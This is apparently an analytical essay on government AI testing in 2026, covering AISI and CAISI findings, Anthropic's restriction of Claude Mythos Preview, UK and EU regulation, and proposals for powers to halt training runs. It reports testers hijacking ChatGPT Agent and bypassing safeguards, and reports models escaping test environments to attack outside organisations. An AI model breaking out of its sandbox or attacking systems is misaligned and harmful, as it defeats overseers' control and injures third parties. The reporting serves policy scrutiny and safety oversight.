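### Weaknesses that testers found and companies fixed

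The clearest cases come from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found in their products. American testers from CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown software flaws. These could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. The testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI model itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

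AISI's testers focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around them. Anthropic let both governments' testers attack its safeguards while it was still developing them. One attack led the company to restructure the safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

The tests almost certainly caused these repairs, since each repair addressed a flaw the testers had reported. The people the companies pay to attack their own products had missed these flaws, though they might have found them later. Both accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publish warnings they ignored. Regular public figures on how many reported weaknesses were fixed and how many were not would show how typical these cases are.

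### Who held back Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic chose to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, and no testing body could have required it to. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and launched Project Glasswing, which limited access to a few major technology companies so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had equally capable tools.

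The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings, including the model's three complete takeovers of a simulated company network, within the following week, which was too late to cause the restriction. AISI had early access, so Anthropic may have heard the results privately beforehand, but Anthropic also had its own tests, and no public document shows that AISI's findings changed its decision. In its published advice, AISI told organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control who can log in and keep thorough records of activity, and it gave no opinion on whether Anthropic should release the model.

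OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is only a rough comparison because Mythos Preview was the stronger model. AISI found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested for hacking, and OpenAI still launched it that spring. This suggests that each company's own policy mattered more than government testers' findings.

AISI's report probably had more effect on whether outsiders believed Anthropic. People tend to be suspicious when a company calls its own product too dangerous to sell. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, wrote that AISI's independent analysis "backs up Anthropic's claims" about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities. He also cited another writer, Drew Breunig, who noticed that AISI's results kept improving as its testers spent more on computing. Breunig reasoned that if this continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers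 spend on exploiting them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows that Willison's summary went somewhat further than the evidence. Epoch AI, an independent research group, gathered the public evidence in June and distinguished two skills. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a weakness in a program, such as code that could corrupt the computer's memory. Developing an exploit means working out how to use a known weakness to crash the program or run an attacker's instructions.

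The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure skill at exploits, into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Sceptics who had argued that the two models were level had looked at scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models were already close to the maximum.

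The gain in finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so they may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. When the model examined curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

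Epoch AI's review is only partly independent of AISI's work, because its index includes AISI's hacking challenges and simulated networks. The simulated networks are among the four tests that account for much of Mythos Preview's jump. If they overstate what models can do, for instance because they have no human defenders, Epoch AI's index includes part of that error. The other three tests came from different groups and also showed large jumps, so the conclusion about exploits would probably hold without AISI's data.

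The restriction lasted about two months. In mid-May, as Shah reported, AISI announced that a newer version of the model had shown an even greater ability to attack. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic evidently thought that the safeguards and the head start for defenders were enough. It may have been right, but again the company made that judgement itself.

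### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. More than two years later, they had not introduced a bill. By then AISI had tested dozens of models, and its results had, if anything, strengthened the case for binding rules.

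At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his reasoning was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

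John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains a model on copyrighted material without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from breaking a ban on training. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the AI company Stability AI in the English courts and had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. This seriously weakens Narayan's argument, because most of the models AISI tests come from American and Chinese companies that train them abroad, and a rule that discourages training in Britain does not restrict their use there.

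Breese attributes the recent pressure for a law to events outside AISI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and reports grew that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Coxon's resignation seems to have drawn more public attention to frontier AI than three years of testing.

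The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had also committed himself before he received the letter from AISI's directors. At the same conference, he promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. The letter reached him roughly two months later and no doubt made his case easier to argue.

AISI may even have made it easier to delay the bill, because while companies voluntarily hand over their models, ministers can say that the present arrangement works and that a law might spoil it. This is a guess, since nobody in government seems to have said so publicly. The loss of access in September, however, gave ministers a good reason to reconsider.

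### The Commission's letters

The European Commission already has a law and is closer to using it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

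Events in the summer prompted the requests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

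The companies disclosed these breaches themselves, and no government assessment played a visible part. Unlike AISI, the Commission could demand an answer and fine a company for breaking the law.

The Commission may still lose the argument, because both breaches happened during tests and the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may cover them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission might also point out that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that description poorly.

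An investigation could also make companies less open. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their accidents and may now face fines, so a competitor that has a similar accident could decide not to disclose it. The Act's duty to report serious incidents makes this less likely, because staying silent would also be legally risky. But if the exemption covers accidents in testing, it may well remove the duty to report them too, which would give companies a reason to say less.

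### Tools and grants

AISI influences research mostly through its software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for writing and running tests of AI models. METR had built its own software for this but had moved its measurements to Inspect by early 2026. METR would have kept testing models without AISI, so the switch changed how it works but not what it studies. The switch makes results easier to compare. It also means that AISI and METR, whose estimates of progress agree closely, now share software as well as a method.

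Epoch AI's index is further evidence that other researchers use AISI's work, but the way AISI publishes its results makes this harder. AISI published its scores as charts, so Epoch AI had to read the numbers off the plots. It also had to leave out one of the most striking results, the completion of the "Cooling Tower" network, because AISI had not published the model's average score. AISI has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since companies could otherwise train their models on the answers, but it could publish a table of results without that risk.

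Irregular, a private firm, has been at least as successful in getting developers to report its tests. Epoch AI found scores for Irregular's simulated attack exercise in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The companies paid for or agreed to these tests and chose to publish the scores, and they could stop doing so.

AISI's grants for research on keeping AI under control are the part of its work that most resembles the old research councils. The programme's £27 million is roughly a quarter of what Alvey spent on AI, in today's money. Small sums can matter in a subject with few other funders, as they did in the 1980s for university projects that only Alvey funded. It would be useful to know what rejected applicants went on to study, because if most found other money and did the same work, the grants have had little effect on the direction of research.

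### Two hours of capital spending

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced new money for AI on 24 October. The package included £120 million for AISI, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total for security at £415 million. The rest was for biosecurity (£165 million), a centre for tracking software vulnerabilities (£70 million) and a national cyber defence programme (£60 million).

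Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, according to the sum of the figures that Fortune (October 2026) gave in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. That is around £550 billion, or more than £60 million an hour, so they would spend the equivalent of AISI's £120 million in new funding in about two hours. Excluding spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, would only raise this to three or four hours. Anthropic's offer of free model use for Project Glasswing, worth up to about £75 million at the company's own prices, was more than half the size of AISI's new funding.

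Testing a model costs far less than building one, so AISI can do a good deal with £120 million. But it lacks the financial influence the SRC had in 1973, when the SRC supplied most of the money for robot research at Edinburgh. The work ended when the SRC stopped funding it, whether or not Michie agreed with Lighthill. A company that dislikes AISI's findings loses no income from AISI, and neither do its researchers. AISI therefore has to persuade the company or someone with power over it, such as a minister, a customer, an insurer or a court.

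This also protects the field from an assessor's mistakes. If AISI wrongly concluded that some approach to AI was a dead end, as Lighthill did with general-purpose robots, companies would keep pursuing it, though they can also ignore AISI when it is right.

### The charges of dependence and capture

Critics of state testing argue that a body that relies on companies for access can't judge them freely. The October package has made this criticism harder to answer. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for the government's new biosecurity laboratory, more than the £165 million the government set aside for biosecurity. The resources are presumably mostly computing and the use of models, valued by the companies themselves. Even so, officials who rely on two companies for a large part of a national laboratory will find it awkward to accuse either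 of recklessness.

AISI can fairly reply that it has published findings its partners would have preferred to avoid, such as its September report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also has no realistic alternative to these partnerships, because a tester without access to unreleased models would be independent but would usually find problems after the public did.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes the opposite charge. He thinks alarm about AI serves the largest companies through *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to control an industry end up protecting its leading firms. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion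 would spend 0.1% of its sales revenue on compliance, but a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend half. Sacks adds that such rules can't work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

This is a reasonable objection to a law that treats all developers alike. It is much weaker against a law limited to frontier AI, which would not cover a start-up adapting a small model. California's law of 2025, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. But exempting small developers also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter, which are the models Sacks wants to leave alone.

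Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the companies have no need to capture the rules because they are writing them. The facts partly support him. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, obtained by Politico, that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold that high would rarely stop Anthropic or its competitors from selling a model, so it would do little to shut out rivals.

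Sacks has also questioned the motives behind the alarm, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Even if that were true and companies profited from the alarm, it would not affect AISI's results, which come from government staff who watched models take over test networks.

The companies have also taken steps that a pure sales campaign would not require. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Both steps presumably cost them money, which makes it less likely that the alarm is only a tactic. The companies may still be acting out of self-interest, since a company that expects rules anyway may want to help write them.

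### Power to stop a training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside assessors to have powers that none now has in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

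Under the proposal described in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for risks involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Companies would have to assess a model when they began training it or using it internally, because it could go wrong or be stolen before release. The government could block a release or stop an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

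The proposal implies that the present system depends on developers' consent, since Amodei would have had little reason to make it if he thought voluntary testing was enough to restrain every developer. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He was writing two months after the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and his own company already had outside evaluators at work.

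The trigger for a block matters as much as who could order one. The earlier draft relied on a forecast of harm in dollars and casualties, but officials have found harm much harder to predict than ability. In November, Amodei favored blocking models that pass a set level of ability without matching safeguards. AISI already measures ability, so a regulator could apply that rule with more confidence, and a company could check the result. The rule would still need tests that the newest models can't complete every time, and AISI is running short of those.

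Amodei's evaluators inside companies would resemble bank supervisors, who work on site and see internal records. They would have the access they need, but they could still become too close to the companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to examine its supervision of banks. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they worked in, even though they had legal powers that AISI lacks.

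Congress is unlikely to settle the matter quickly. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI's founders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on the most capable AI but, by Parekh's reading, gave the government no role in enforcing them. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill. It would need the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Until a law passes, an American tester who finds that a model is too dangerous to train can tell the company, the White House and perhaps the public, but the company will decide whether to stop.
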